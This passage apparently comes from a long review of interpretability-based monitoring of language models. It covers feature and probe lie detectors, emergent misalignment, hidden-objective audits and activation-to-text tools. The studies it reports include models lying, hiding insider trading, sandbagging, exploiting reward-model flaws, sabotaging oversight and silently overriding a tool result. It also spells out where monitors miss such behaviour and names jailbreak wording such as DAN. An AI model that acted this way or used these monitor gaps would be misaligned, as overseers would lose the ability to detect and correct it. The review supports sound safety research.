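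To test whether a monitor would have detected the lies, the team searched the labels of a published Gemma feature set for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". They found features labelled "deception and betrayal" (14971), "falsehoods in political speech" (1741), "deception and manipulation" (6442) and "misinformation in news contexts" (10248). These four stayed at zero during most of the lies, and also on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a model acting as a stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers. Only feature 5665, whose label concerned secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

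Feature 5665 may still be a poor lie detector. The game is about secret roles, so the feature could fire just as reliably when an honest liberal speaks. The paper gives no figures for honest speeches or for how many lies each silent feature missed, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate or an AUC.

The team then tried to stop the lying. Goodfire's tool for Llama 3.3 70B lets a user set a feature from −1, which suppresses it, to +1, which maximises it. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, scheming, concealment and identity while the model played the leader of the slugs. The model kept claiming to be a snail, even when the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. The tool did work, since suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

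An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the model much less coherent. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. If a feature with a grammatical label affects confession more than the features labelled as related to deception, bad labels are probably at least part of the problem.

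However, failing to steer a model with a feature is only weak evidence that the feature can't detect lies. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied models playing another game of hidden roles and found two features that detected deception well but could not make the model lie less when used for steering. A feature can respond to a lie without helping to cause it, and suppressing features one at a time won't stop a lie that the model can produce in other ways.

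### The insider-trading prompts

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the feature labels. They assembled 149 prompts that tempted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, acting as a stockbroker, to trade on inside information. They sorted its responses into those that made the trade, those that identified the trade without making it, and all others, which they counted as refusals. Most responses were refusals. They then plotted the activity of all the features together in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters, both with a labelled set of about 65,000 features for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and with an unlabelled set of the same size for the 70B model.

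The team concludes that the features together contain information that the labelled ones miss. But the two experiments measure different things, because a model can make an illegal trade without saying anything false. The clusters separate trading from refusing, and nobody sorted the responses into lies and honest statements. The features that differed most between the groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These features may have responded to trade orders, or to prompts that invited them.

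The map also has no error rate. The 149 prompts recombine phrases from one existing library, so near-copies could cluster together whatever the model was doing. Training a classifier on some of the phrases and testing it on others would have given an accuracy figure that didn't depend on near-copies.

*The Secret Agenda* shows that a developer who chose features by searching their labels could have missed many obvious lies, but it can't establish whether lying was spread across many directions, mislabelled or missing from the feature set. To find out, the team would have needed to compare a linear probe with a classifier over all the features, on both honest speeches and lies.

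### Many features for lying, read together

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, came closer to that test. They used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. Like DeLeeuw and colleagues, they searched feature labels for words such as "lie" and "deceit", but they kept all 1,598 matches. They took each feature's highest, lowest and average value over the reply and used logistic regression to weight these values.

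This detector had an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a probe on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers expected the features to help most when labelled examples were scarce, since the relevant features had already been picked out, but with only 300 examples the raw activations were again much better. So a large group of features with deception labels can detect many lies even if individual features are useless. It is less clear how much the labels contributed, because 1,598 randomly chosen features might also do fairly well.

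Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, dropped the selection by label altogether. They gave classifiers all 131,072 features from a layer about two-thirds of the way up Gemma 2 27B, and trained the same kinds of classifier on the raw activations. They tested both on four kinds of lie from a public benchmark. In one, the model falsely tells a user what it is, for instance that it is human. In another, it denies knowing the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret. The remaining two concern dangerous knowledge, with the model either choosing a wrong answer or claiming not to know how to do something. The AUCs for logistic regression were:

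| Kind of lie | Raw, trained on DolusChat | Features, trained on DolusChat | Raw, trained on the same kind | Features, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

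Classifiers using features and those using raw activations score about the same throughout, but only half of the table is informative. The classifiers trained on DolusChat mostly did no better than guessing on the new kinds of lie, and two detectors that both fail will tend to have similar scores. The classifiers trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on had a signal to detect, and features scored within 0.03 of raw activations in every one of those tests.

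If that result holds in other models, the full feature set keeps most of the signal for lying, and monitors miss it because they rely on a few named features. This could also explain the gap Cundy and Gleave found, since choosing features by label excludes any that help detect lies but have unrelated labels. The two studies used different models and data, though, so the Llama autoencoder may just have lost more of the signal. Training a classifier on DolusChat with all of that autoencoder's features would show which explanation is right.

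For the better-performing classifiers, Moustafa and colleagues also added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after each reply, filled in the answer "No", and read the last token. This resembles Tillman and Mossing's "prompted probing", so a monitor that reads only the reply could detect less deception.

Scores fell further below 0.5 in a second model, Mistral Small 3.1. When the model denied dangerous knowledge, raw probes trained on DolusChat had AUCs of 0.13 and 0.14 at the two layers tested, so they rated a lie as more honest than a truthful answer more than 85% of the time. Training on the same kind of lie raised the AUC to about 0.95, which shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect it. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a denial made for safety's sake in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. Another possibility is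 that the probe had learned to associate cautious refusals with honesty, and these denials sound similar.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Researchers usually collect lies by telling a model to lie, because models seldom lie otherwise, but a monitor has to catch the lies a model tells without being told to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on each kind of lie separately, using Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They paired each lie with a truthful reply to the same scenario and measured how often the probe gave the lie the higher score. Some probes were trained on the model's own replies and others on replies written in advance.

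For instructed lies, the AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, the probes trained on the model's own replies scored 0.61 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, while the other probes scored 0.54 and 0.53. At the alarm level the team set for actual use, the probes flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's.

The overall AUCs, 0.94 and 0.98, didn't show this because few of the lies were spontaneous. The smaller model told 271 spontaneous lies out of 2,979, and the larger one told 122 out of 2,928. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would have AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.98.

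The team doesn't take this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. In one scenario, a logistics system had let through shipments containing explosives. The reply labelled deceptive disclosed this in almost the same words as the truthful one, and the probe's scores for the two were within 0.01 of each other. Some of the missed lies may therefore be replies a careful reader would call honest.

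A probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of lie it was trained on. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on either spontaneous or instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on both. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had an AUC of 0.981 on spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies had a perfect AUC on instructed lies but at best 0.918 on spontaneous ones. In the instructed examples, the prompt told the model whether to be honest, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, which is absent when a model lies unprompted.

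A probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied, scored just 0.604, so most of the signal behind the 0.981 score appears during the reply. This suggests that the higher-scoring probe learned more than which scenarios tempt the model to lie. The spontaneous lies in Luikham's tests were probably also plainer than the ones the Llama probes missed. Each scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a language model labelled the results, agreeing with a human on 85% of judgements about fabrication and 82% about omission.

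With far more training data, raw-activation probes can detect lies that can't be identified from the text alone. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, nearly all containing statements that could be checked against something earlier in the transcript or against common knowledge. Their most complex probe is a small neural network that reads the final exchange at six layers. They tested it on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them had.

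After the researchers removed the models' written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. The probe still separated them with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and raising false alarms on 3% of the honest denials. The AUC reached 0.997 in a test that compared statements about a model's real hidden goal with statements about other goals. Recognising which model it was reading would not explain this second result, though it might explain the first. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting.

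Particular probes fail on spontaneous lies, but better training data corrects at least some of this failure, so it doesn't mean that raw activations lack the signal. All the probes in *Telling FIBS* read raw activations. Testing whether a sparse autoencoder's features retain that signal would be very informative, because no label or cue in the wording could help detect the lies.

### Harmful requests and harmful replies

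Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, argue that success at detecting harmful requests doesn't show that a probe can monitor the model's behaviour, since a model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In one of their examples, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe for harmful requests correctly gives this exchange a high score, 0.998, and a probe for unsafe replies correctly gives it a low one, 0.069.

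In the main comparison, probes detected harmful requests better than a group of three ordinary text-based safety classifiers, with an AUC of 0.98 versus 0.90. They had no advantage in detecting harmful replies from the model, where the probes scored 0.83 and the classifiers 0.84.

Li and colleagues then trained new probes directly on whether the reply was safe, using only the last token of the prompt. For Llama, the AUC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where a probe can't succeed just by detecting harm. For three other models, it was between 0.889 and 0.938. This experiment also changed the formatting and separated training and test requests more strictly, so the change of target doesn't account for the whole improvement over the earlier 0.83. Still, the results show that information predicting whether the reply will be safe is present before the model starts writing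 it.

The team found other ways that test results can overstate how well a probe works. When they changed the persona the model was playing, the length of the reply alone predicted the label in Llama with an AUC of 0.995. When they altered the activations directly, they could reverse the probe's ranking of safe and unsafe cases in all ten setups they attacked, though a user who can only type prompts can't do this.

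Feature labels also blur the distinction between the prompt and the model's behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on tests. In two sandbagging models, the most active features included some related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor who relied on labels would have had good reason to suspect a model that was not sandbagging.

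### The toxic persona feature

The best result for features comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The examples might be insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

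Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for features that explain the change. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the extra training and ranked all 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their average value had risen. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to the original model to see whether it caused malicious answers. When they subtracted the directions of the ten features with the strongest effect from the misaligned models, those models behaved better.

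The most important of these features was tenth in the original ranking. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. The rise in its activation, averaged over a single question, was enough to perfectly separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their collection.

The feature also rose before the models' misalignment score did. When the team mixed good and bad examples, the feature rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, while the score was still 0%. The score didn't rise until bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This is an early warning if the models with 5% bad data misbehave in ways that the 44 questions don't reveal, and a false alarm if they don't. Another of the team's experiments supports the early-warning reading. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0%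 on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active in it, and broader tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

Even here, one feature didn't capture everything. Adding the toxic persona direction led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase errors. Models trained on subtly wrong advice activated a different mixture of the ten features from those trained on absurdly wrong advice. A monitor for the toxic persona could detect roughly this kind of misbehaviour, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a particular answer was false.

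Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and had questions that reliably produced it. The extra training was short and narrow, so the original and retrained models were otherwise similar, and the misalignment was one of the largest differences between them. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise those four as important.

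### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of its training data. The audit shows that features can be useful to investigators who don't know what they are looking for, but the teams' success can't be credited to features alone.

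A smaller follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, applied a public sparse autoencoder to a deceptive model that Anthropic had released for research. It compared replies in which the model concealed its behaviour with replies in which it confessed. With tens of thousands of features, an ordinary 5% significance test would flag thousands by chance, so the analysis used a much stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. Forty-three features passed, and the pattern recurred in separately released data.

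The signal appeared only when the analysis was limited to the model's replies, and pooling the features over the whole conversation removed it. If a reply makes up 50 tokens of a 1,000-token conversation, averaging over all the tokens shrinks a difference in the reply to a twentieth of its size. Some of the 43 features also seem to reflect ordinary patterns of language that the deceptive training had strengthened. Concealing and confessing usually involve different words, so a few of these features might respond just as strongly to an honest denial.

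### What made the difference

The successful studies mostly chose their features by comparing behaviour and read the labels afterwards. The OpenAI team would have found little by searching 2.1 million labels for "misalignment", because the features that mattered were about unpleasant characters and sarcasm. *The Secret Agenda* chose its features by their labels. This difference alone could explain much of the contrast in results, and it is the easiest one to fix.

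The OpenAI team also had a baseline, because they measured how far a feature rose above its level in the original model. A monitor watching a single conversation must use the feature's absolute value, which varies with the topic. The best baseline available to a developer is usually honest conversations of the same kind, and *The Secret Agenda* reports none.

The behaviours may also differ in how easily an autoencoder can learn a feature for them. A persona affects whole passages, and nasty characters are common in fiction and online arguments, so an autoencoder reduces its error by learning a feature for them. Lying about a role in a game may take one short sentence with no characteristic vocabulary, and whether that sentence is a lie depends on how it relates to text several pages earlier. A single feature could track this only if the model computes the mismatch between the two and represents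 it strongly enough for the autoencoder to learn it.

The game could test that directly. Researchers could give the same model either role and have it make either claim, with equal numbers of all four combinations:

| | Claims to be a liberal | Claims to be the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a liberal** | Honest | Lie |
| **Is the leader** | Lie | Honest |

A feature that responds only to the role or only to the claim would have an AUC of 0.5 for lying. Researchers could rank the features on the political version of the game and test them on the snails and slugs version. Comparing the best single feature with a classifier over all the features and a raw-activation probe would then show whether the labels, the spread of the signal or the autoencoder caused the problem for DeLeeuw and colleagues. The researchers would have to write some of the speeches themselves, since a liberal has no reason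 to claim to be the leader, and a model may process a lie written for it differently from one it generated. They should therefore also check any detector they find on lies that the models generated themselves.

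## Attempts to widen coverage, and what developers run

When a feature set misses a concept, a developer can train a better feature set, find another way to read the activations, or use probes for detection and keep features for exploration. Researchers have tried all three, and companies now run monitors based on features, on probes and on written descriptions of activations.

### Training on relevant text

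Autoencoders rarely learn features for concepts that are rare in their training data, so an obvious remedy is to train them on more text containing those concepts. Kissane and colleagues tried this in 2024 with refusal, which is common in chats and rare on web pages. Autoencoders trained on chats reconstructed a small chat model's refusal direction more faithfully, and with fewer features, than autoencoders trained on general text. This measures coverage directly, but for only one concept. The result was less encouraging in DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, where extra chat data closed only about half the gap.

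Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, adapted a Llama Scope feature set to safety text. The set has 131,072 features and reads layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. They continued its training on 654 million tokens, half from general text and half from 51 public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, safety conversations and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Variance explained rose from 73.0% to 84.3% on held-out safety text and from 75.6% to 76.0% on general text. The adaptation therefore did no visible harm on general text, although rare concepts could be lost with little effect on the average.

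The team also counted safety-related features, meaning those that fire on a larger share of safety prompts than of ordinary instructions. The count rose from 54,390 to 58,729 on a dataset of harmful prompts, and from 30,861 to 34,367 on prompts that only look harmful. Judging by their labels, most of the added features respond to harmful topics, such as money laundering, stalking, illegal online marketplaces and Ponzi schemes. Others respond to standard jailbreak wording, such as telling the model to enter "Developer Mode" or adopt a persona called DAN.

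These totals are hard to trust because the rule counts about 41% of the original feature set as safety-related. The 50 features that scored highest on the harmful prompts include one labeled as being about pedicures and another about anime communities. A language model that read the labels of nearly all the original features marked only 11,470 as safety-related. Labels also miss some relevant features, but the two methods clearly count different things.

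It is also unclear how many of the features are new. Of the adapted set's safety-related features on the harmful prompts, 11,776 have index numbers that were not in the original safety-related group. But training had rotated the features' decoder directions, with an average cosine of 0.73 between old and new, so the same number doesn't necessarily refer to the same thing in both sets. The money-laundering feature might be new, or the original set might have had a similar feature under another number.

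Li and colleagues used the features to choose examples for training models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The adapted set gave slightly better overall results on one model and worse results on another. They measured reconstruction and counted features, but because they weren't building a monitor, they didn't test whether the adapted set detects any concept better. A team could test this with few resources by fitting the same classifiers to the old and new features, adding a probe on the raw activations for comparison, and trying them all on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The prompts would have to be new because the adapted autoencoder's training text included prompts from the study's benchmarks.

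### Nested and larger feature sets

Matryoshka training goes after absorption instead of missing text. It puts the features in order and requires the first few to rebuild the activation as well as they can by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the version rebuilt from the first $m$ features only.

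In the earlier example, an ordinary threat produces the activation $p$ and blackmail produces $p + c$. Suppose the innermost group contains only the threat feature. The group's squared error on blackmail is 1 if that feature fires and 2 if it stays at zero. Absorption still saves one active feature, which lowers the loss by $\lambda$, but it now also adds 1 to the error. It therefore reduces the total loss only when $\lambda$ is above 1, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it does so at any $\lambda$ above zero.

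The drawback is that an inner group is in effect an autoencoder with too few features, which causes hedging. The threat feature may fire on blackmail again, but its direction may tilt towards blackmail. The count of land-cover classes did measure coverage, and there the Matryoshka set did somewhat better than BatchTopK but worse than the raw numbers. In the crowded synthetic test, it failed like most of the others. Nesting seems to help a little, but neither test involved a safety concept in a language model.

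Developers can also change an autoencoder's size. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for three models in the Qwen3 family. The millions in the title are a total across many autoencoders. For the smallest model, they trained autoencoders at three places in each of 28 layers, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features at each place. One set of the larger autoencoders has about 5.5 million features in total, but a monitor that reads a single place in that model can use at most about 65,000, half as many as with the Llama Scope set.

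The larger sets were not always better. On what attention adds to the activation, the 65,000-feature autoencoders preserved the model's predictions less reliably than the 16,000-feature ones with the same L0. He and colleagues suggest splitting and absorption as the cause. They measured variance explained and the rise in loss, then strengthened features that had been active while a model declined to explain hacking. This pushed the models towards refusing, so the feature sets contain something that influences refusal.

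The scoring counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it doesn't establish how much of refusal those features cover. In Kazei's experiment, the model often opened like a refusal and then answered anyway, which is a good reason to distrust that kind of count. A detection test would also need to include refusals in other wording and for other reasons.

### Turning activations into text

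In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder, which replaces the list of feature values with an English description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The description isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, and one sentence can express a combination that would otherwise take many features.

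The system uses three copies of the same language model. The first, the model under study, stays unchanged. The researchers run it on some text, take its activation $h$ on one token at a middle or late layer, and scale $h$ to length 1.

The second copy, called the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's list of numbers with the activation. Without access to the text that produced the activation, the verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.

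The third copy, the activation reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and nothing else. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation on the last token into a guess at the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

AV stands for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor. The reconstructor receives only the description, so an accurate reconstruction means the description contained much of the activation's content.

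The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a string of separate words and ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on those. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty also keeps its writing from drifting too far.

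Starting from plain copies didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. The team therefore first trained both copies on short text summaries, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. After this stage, the descriptions explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%. The original Llama Scope set explained a similar share, 73 to 76%, but the figures are only roughly comparable because of the rescaling and the different models. The summaries may also have biased the verbalizer towards what Claude expects a model to be thinking about. The team acknowledges this possibility but did not study it closely.

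The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that hides information in word order or odd phrasing. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a stricter check by scoring descriptions with a second reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer. It also judges each claim in a description separately.

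Another worry is that the verbalizer only guesses the nearby text and rephrases it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives good evidence against this. It used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, three from each base model. The verbalizer, which had been trained only on the original base model, gave three different answers on identical text, so it must have been using the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that a natural language autoencoder explains nearly as much variance when applied to lightly retrained versions of the model it was trained on.

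The descriptions can also contain information that a model fails to give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on identifying attributes such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The model received either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from it. The researchers phrased the questions in 32 ways, and with almost every phrasing the model was more accurate when given the descriptions.

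### What the descriptions revealed in Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, so the team looked for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and found them.

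In another case, a user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, and a rigged calculator returned 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The text descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A graph built from features then helped to confirm this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions referred to deception only on the token where Opus gave its answer, so the team doubts that it had planned to deceive.

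The finding most relevant to monitoring concerned evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. The team took 50 random tokens from each transcript, described the activation on each, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never said in any of them that it suspected a test. The method also flagged 26% of transcripts from a standard set of programming problems and under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

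The any-of-50 rule is sensitive enough that if one description in a thousand mentioned testing by mistake, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The flag rate was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the team changed things that should affect the belief. Pushing the activations along a direction that represents being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within the noise. The method therefore tracks evaluation awareness, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the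 time.

The hidden-objective game compared natural language autoencoders with features. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores replies during training. An AI auditor had to discover the objective behind the target's resulting odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the target's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

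The sparse autoencoder's failure in this game is a fairly clear case of a coverage gap. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the auditors' reports include no feature for the idea that connected the habits. The other tool's descriptions sometimes referred explicitly to known reward-model biases. Both tools had been trained on general text that never mentioned the fictional study behind the objective.

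But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from the study. Some of its output could have come from those weights instead of the activation it was given. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how much. The layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way up the model described specific habits but never the reward model. An auditor who picked that layer would have missed the motive.

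### Invention and omission

Descriptions of activations often contain false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. One description said a text about Korean history mentioned a source that wasn't in it, and another attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

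The reconstructor helps only a little in telling true claims from false ones. If a claim is true of the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average it does, but the results for individual claims are too noisy to rely on. All of these checks also concern claims about the text, which a person can verify by reading it. A safety monitor needs claims about what the model intends, which are harder to verify.

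Descriptions can also leave out things a monitor needs to catch. In the blackmail evaluation, Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions detected this less often than simply reading the reply did. Sampling explains part of the gap: if a suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token reply, 50 random tokens will miss it 78% of the time. But the suspicion was also missing from the descriptions of tokens right next to it.

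The training objective gives a reason to expect such omissions. Like a sparse autoencoder, the verbalizer is trained on reconstruction averaged over ordinary text, so mentioning a rare concept that barely shifts the activation improves reconstruction only slightly. The reconstructions leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, which a model may be unable to describe even though other tools can detect them.

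So a description that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence of honesty, for much the same reason that a feature at zero is. A sparse autoencoder's omissions are stable, though, so a developer can test whether feature 5665 fires on a thousand known lies. A verbalizer can describe the same activation differently each time, and nobody can easily trace which part of the activation led to which words.

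### Probes for detection, other tools for exploration

Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to adopt more modest goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full. Instead, it would pick problems that matter for safety and measure progress on a test task, such as finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. In his talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence.

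The team also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. For a concept that someone has already chosen and can label, that method is a linear probe, and a companion post gives probes as its example of monitoring. Features are then worth using only for what a probe can't do, such as suggesting what to look for. The detector comparisons support this division, since features mostly performed worse than probes but were good at exposing flaws in datasets.

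If developers rely on a feature set to suggest concepts, they may never build a probe for a concept that has no feature or is spread over a hundred features. A team could reduce this risk by exploring with several tools, including text descriptions and reading transcripts.

There is still a case for better feature sets. The same set can be used for thousands of concepts with almost no extra computation, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic tests suggest that a set with the right directions could even outperform linear probes. But no one has yet shown that any of the recent improvements closes the gap for a safety concept in a language model. Text descriptions have a better record on concepts nobody had chosen in advance, but that record comes largely from one company's audits, and each description takes far more computation to produce.

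### Monitors in use

The Gemini monitor is a set of probes for cyber misuse that Google DeepMind now runs in versions of Gemini available to users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, describes the research behind them. Probes that worked on short prompts did badly on long ones, which are common in practice because users can paste in whole codebases.

This can happen with the probe that learns which tokens to read, because its weights must add up to 1. Suppose one token reveals an attack and gets a raw weight of $e^5$, or about 148, while every other token gets 1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the revealing token receives 43% of the total weight. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it receives about 0.15%, which is too little to have much effect on the probe's output.

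DeepMind addressed this by using the highest score on any token instead of a weighted average, so that a signal keeps its full strength however long the prompt is. A longer prompt gives more chances for an accidental high score, but the highest accidental score grows slowly with length. With independent, normally distributed noise, the highest of 200 readings is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4. For some kinds of input, the new design was not enough, and the probes also needed varied training data.

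DeepMind also recommends pairing the probe with a language model prompted to judge the same text. The probe can run on everything because it reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway. The language model, which takes more compute, only needs to examine what the probe flags. At the 5% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier, it would have to read about one prompt in twenty.

In 2025, Goodfire and the Japanese internet company Rakuten also put classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features into production, to find personal data in users' messages. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the accuracy and cost it reports for the system. Names, addresses and phone numbers are favourable targets, because they appear in the text and people can label them without knowing the model's internal state. Success at detecting them is therefore little reason to expect that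 a similar classifier could detect lying.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough that Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis of monitors it runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

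One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also more often has to investigate real incidents, and often needs to find out what a model was representing when it acted.

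In May 2026, Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because of the compute they require. Describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would mean generating about 500,000 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 tokens of transcript. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. A translation tool that used less compute would help, as would reading only a few well-chosen tokens or only the conversations that a probe has flagged.

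Once an activation has been translated into text, an ordinary language model can search it for signs of trouble. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares different translation tools by giving their output to the same kind of text monitor. One alternative is an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the text's author is lying. Direct questions are convenient for monitoring, but the oracle may answer with a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, rewording the question shifted their scores by as much as 10%, and one oracle explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks with a made-up, unrelated story about brand names.
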